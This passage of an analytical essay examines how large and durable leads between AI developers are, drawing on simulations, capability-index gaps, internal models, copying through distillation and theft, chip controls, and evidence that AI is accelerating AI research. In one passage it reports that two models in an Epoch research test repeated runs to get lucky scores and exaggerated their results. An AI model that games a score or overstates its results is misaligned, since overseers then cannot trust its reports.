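Suppose the leader's technology is 10 percent better than its rival's and β is zero. If λ is −0.14, the lead shrinks to less than 1 percent in 20 years. If λ is 0.1, the leader's technology is about twice as good as its rival's after the same period.

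Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with different values for these and other quantities. The blocs converged in about a fifth of them, whether the head start was 3 months or 24. A longer head start mainly made the final gap more extreme. When investment responded quickly, the leader became at least 100 times richer within 20 years in 46 percent of simulations with a 3-month head start and 62 percent with a 24-month one. Simulations with a positive λ produced 96 percent of all the hundredfold gaps. Nearly all the rest arose because the leader kept reinvesting its income in hardware.

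These percentages are not forecasts, because Sytsma drew λ evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive in about five out of eight simulations. The form of the equations also means that the length of a head start has little effect on whether a gap grows or shrinks. The highest values of λ cannot describe a real economy for long, since at 0.5 a 10 percent lead would become a more than millionfold lead in ten years.

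The model does help separate how long a lead is from whether it tends to grow, which Kokotajlo's original argument treated as one question. A two-year lead can fade if rivals tend to catch up, and even a three-month lead can keep growing if AI progress reinforces itself strongly enough.

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. Strong measures to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12 percent of cases with it. Acting earlier worked better. A bloc with a fifth of the leader's income might struggle to impose such measures unless it controlled something the leader needed, such as the machines that make advanced chips.

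## How quickly rivals catch up in AI

The companies with the best public AI models are at most a few months apart, which fits the Industrial Revolution better than the rise of humans. But evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is speeding up AI research inside at least one leading company. Yudkowsky expected this kind of feedback to let one project get far ahead of all the others.

### Gaps between released models

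Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its researchers assume that a model's score on a test depends on the model's capability *C* and the test's difficulty *D*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a·(C − D)))

Here *a* measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should get half the marks. Epoch can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took tests in common with both.

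In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The three-point gap is easier to understand when converted into time. In Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, has 154 points. The best score therefore rose by about 15 points in eleven months, and at that pace Google was about two months behind.

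Even that may be too precise, because Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, also written for Epoch, gives Astra 166 points instead of 169, a difference as large as Google's whole gap. Lee also finds that the leader depends on the subject. Astra set a record in mathematics, but an older Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, beat it at software engineering by 167 to 164.

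Newer models have not broken the tie. In Kelly Hong's 2026 report on how well AI can do Epoch's own work, one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI top the index. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law, but finds it poor at software engineering.

Analysts often give the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage of test scores. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the gap at 10 to 15 percent on average over the previous year, 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 percent in October.

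Percentages like these make two models look closer than they are when both score near the top. If one model answers 98 percent of a test's questions correctly and another answers 95 percent, the gap is about 3 percent, but the weaker model fails two and a half times as many questions. A developer can also train a model to score higher on well-known tests without making it much more useful.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed models by a clearer margin. Mantell and Stewart describe a version of the ECI that covers only cybersecurity, on which the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. OpenAI's closed models reached 157 in March and 162 in April, so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. By October the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

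The gap between open-weight and closed models may be wider in ordinary work. When Epoch gave six models realistic tasks from its own office, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks that the best closed models did well.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

None of these comparisons covers models that a company uses but has not released. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Many employees no longer believed the more powerful models could be released safely, and some staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only.

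*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, uses Anthropic's data to estimate the gap. Two of Anthropic's internal models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models of the same date on AECI, the company's own version of the index. Anthropic's scores were rising by 29 points a year, so this lead amounted to about three weeks.

The lead was larger in AI research, the work that matters most for feedback. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz looked at an unreleased system that Anthropic calls Model 2, which was only 1.5 points ahead on the general index. But on a test of how well AI could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, compared with 54.8 for Mythos Preview and 50.3 for Mythos 5. A company could therefore have a modest lead in general ability and a much bigger one in AI research.

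AI companies can also do more with the same model than their customers can. In Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford guesses that these companies run their own AI with about 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do.

Rivals may also have unreleased models, so outsiders cannot simply add a few weeks or months to the American lead. But if American companies stopped releasing their best models while Chinese companies continued, the gap between released models would shrink even if the real gap were growing.

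### How rivals copy

The most open way to copy rivals is to read what they publish. Google researchers described the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept the method secret, but four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its own training method.

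A rival can also copy a model by training its own model on the original's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation can transfer a skill without revealing how the original developer produced it, but it works only on models the copier can access.

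Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them. A group from OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, and several of them had worked on GPT-3, then the most capable language model. Five years later, Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI.

Rivals can steal a finished model or the method behind it. A stolen model is useful at once but starts to go out of date, and knowing the method helps the thief build the next one. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers while secretly working for Chinese firms.

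The leading companies think that information can help their rivals. Anthropic allowed METR, an outside evaluator, to examine confidential data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI was more open about one measure of its progress, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing the data gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

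### Whether algorithms are easier to copy than chips

How much secrets matter depends on where progress comes from. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, meaning better ways to train and run models. He still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

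Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's most surprising figure, which is that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. A modern AI chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and developers might get 40 percent of that in practice. With 30,000 such chips, 10^26 operations would take a little over three months:

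10^26 / (30,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days

Many companies and governments could afford that. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) worried that these figures undermine plans to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large groups of chips. Another user replied that the figure covers "most" models, so the largest ones, such as Mythos, may have needed more.

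The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. If each cost $30,000, that would be 100,000 chips. A developer that had them all could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a month.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. Since November 19, 2026, a rule has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. According to unnamed sources in a Business Times article, the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

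Finding a good training method can take a huge number of experiments, most of which fail, while using a known method may take a single large run. Chip controls should therefore slow a rival's own discoveries more than they slow its copying. A leader that relies on better algorithms needs to keep them secret, because a few pages of notes could spare a rival much of the research.

However, some algorithms are of little use without enough chips. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations but 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A small laboratory that stole it would gain almost nothing, while a large Chinese company could gain nearly as much as an American one.

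Algorithms are easier to hide than data centers, which show up in satellite photographs and electricity bills. They are also easier to copy, because a rival that steals a method does not need a factory to reproduce it. A lead in algorithms may therefore be hard for outsiders to see and easy to lose. By contrast, outsiders can see roughly who has chips, and a country cannot get more of them just by learning how they work.

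The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals but cannot see their data. If so, even a company at the frontier doesn't know how large its lead in algorithms is, or whether it has one.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence that AI is now improving AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

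METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This meant Anthropic had made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. Reasonable changes to the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up still under way by late 2026, though other factors probably contributed when it began.

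Mowshowitz reports a lower estimate of about 1.7 times from public models alone, before METR added the newest internal models. This is a small but direct sign that progress inside the company is greater than its releases show.

Ajeya Cotra estimates how much faster the researchers must be working in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. If better algorithms and more computing power each supplied half of the old growth, and only algorithms sped up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double total growth. Kaplan's view implies that algorithms supplied more than half, which would bring the figure closer to two.

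Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple formula in which labor and experiments matter equally:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labor × computing power for experiments)

Tripling progress with the same computing power would then take nine times as much labor. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times as much because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Anthropic employees informally report a twelvefold gain.

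The agreement between these numbers is weaker than it looks. If labor mattered twice as much as computing power in the formula, tripling progress would take only about five times as much labor. People also judge their own speed badly. In a METR experiment in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. AI has improved enormously since then, but people may not have become better at estimating its effect.

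METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a newer experiment that does not rely on self-reports. METR gave researchers eight hours to make a training program run faster and randomly assigned each of them one of two Claude models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment was a small pilot on one well-defined task, and it measured the benefit of a newer model over an older one, not of AI over no AI.

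The strongest challenge to METR's explanation is that Anthropic may have been late to a change that OpenAI had already made. The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist, in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), notes that OpenAI's pace of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If AI feedback had added a second doubling, the best models should have been improving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company's pace seems to have doubled only once.

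METR's results give this some support. When it included models from all developers, progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.4. METR suggests that earlier scores may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's models, or that other companies tune theirs more closely to the tests. But METR had seen evidence that nostalgebraist had not, and it concluded that AI was the main cause of the acceleration by late 2026. Both explanations can be partly true if reasoning methods started the acceleration and AI sustained it.

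The disputed cause of Anthropic's acceleration matters for the historical comparisons. If the cause was AI feedback, Anthropic's lead could grow, but if it was adopting reasoning methods about a year after OpenAI, the acceleration would be an example of catching up.

### OpenAI's faster progress in pretraining

OpenAI's data come from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The usual measure is loss, or log-perplexity. If *p* is the probability that a model gives to each piece of text that actually comes next, then

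loss = −(average of ln *p*)

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzed 13 models that OpenAI had tested on part of its own code. The loss, which is lower when a model predicts better, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are becoming generally more capable seven times as fast. Pretraining doesn't include reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had similar losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

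General capability scores show no similar break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models may differ in how well they use longer answers.

The acceleration may also have little to do with AI feedback. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problems and applied two years of human research at once. Consistent with this, Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. That slow start makes the later pace look more dramatic. OpenAI's data are therefore good evidence that pretraining suddenly improved, but weak evidence of why.

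They don't help measure the lead over Anthropic either. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December, but each company tests its models on its own data and in its own units. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

### Whether AI can invent a method by itself

A project would need much less from outside if its AI could make important discoveries without human help. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test of this ability. Epoch asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published but the model had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access.

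On a generous reading, Sol's method gave 35 percent of the human method's improvement, but adjusting for its slower speed cut this to 15 percent. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs to get a better score by luck, and both exaggerated their results.

Owen and Bye also report on two newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score with a partial version of the published method, and Fable 5.1 tried the method but gave up after poor results. Neither fully matched the original researchers. These results are relevant to copying as well as invention, because they show that knowing a method does not guarantee being able to make it work.

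The test covers one technique and a few models, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than those of a year earlier. It also doesn't contradict METR, because researchers can work much faster with AI that writes and runs their experiments, even if that AI has poor judgment about which experiments to try. In late 2026, the feedback still seemed to depend on people.

### What each comparison predicts

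The table compares what each historical case would lead a forecaster to expect with the evidence at the end of 2026.

| Comparison | Expected pattern | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of humans | Feedback lets one project pull away, and others cannot use its discoveries | Research is speeding up, but two companies share the lead |
| Farming | Several groups reach the same stage independently | Several developers are close, but they learn from one another |
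| Industry | Rivals copy methods within years, while the leader keeps an advantage in production | Rivals catch up in months, and chips remain a barrier |
| Atomic bomb | One project jumps ahead, and even a well-informed rival needs years | No public model has had a lead of years |

The industrial comparison fits the public gaps best. The atomic comparison fits worst, although a hidden model could change that. The Manhattan Project's secrecy hid a far larger jump. The comparison with the rise of humans is partly right on one important prediction, because AI does seem to be speeding up its own development. But the widening gap between the leaders that Yudkowsky expected to follow has not appeared.

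One reason may be that several companies benefit from the feedback at the same time. If Anthropic and OpenAI both double their pace, neither gains on the other, but both pull away from developers that lack good enough AI or enough chips to use it. Similarly, in the nineteenth century Germany and the United States caught up with Britain while most of Asia fell further behind.

A follower can stay the same number of months behind the leader while falling further behind in discoveries. If progress is now twice as fast, the six or seven months between open-weight and closed models contain as much progress as 12 to 14 months did before. To stay six months behind, a follower has to speed up as much as the leader. If the gap grows in months, especially between companies with similar numbers of chips, that would be a sign that feedback is helping the leader more than copying is helping followers.

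These measures are much less informative about military or political power. The cybersecurity index comes closest, but we cannot tell from a higher score whether a model could get into a particular country's weapons systems, or whether the defenders would fix the flaws first. On Ding's account, a country can also have the best models and still use them less widely than its rivals. Who controls the models matters too, since a government could take over a company that is only slightly ahead and give it far more money, chips and secret data.

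In 1949, American officials could count their atomic bombs, but they needed Harmon's committee to estimate what the bombs would do to Soviet industry and armies. Similarly, a seven-month lead on a test of AI systems is more a measure of how far ahead the leader is than of what that lead would let it do.
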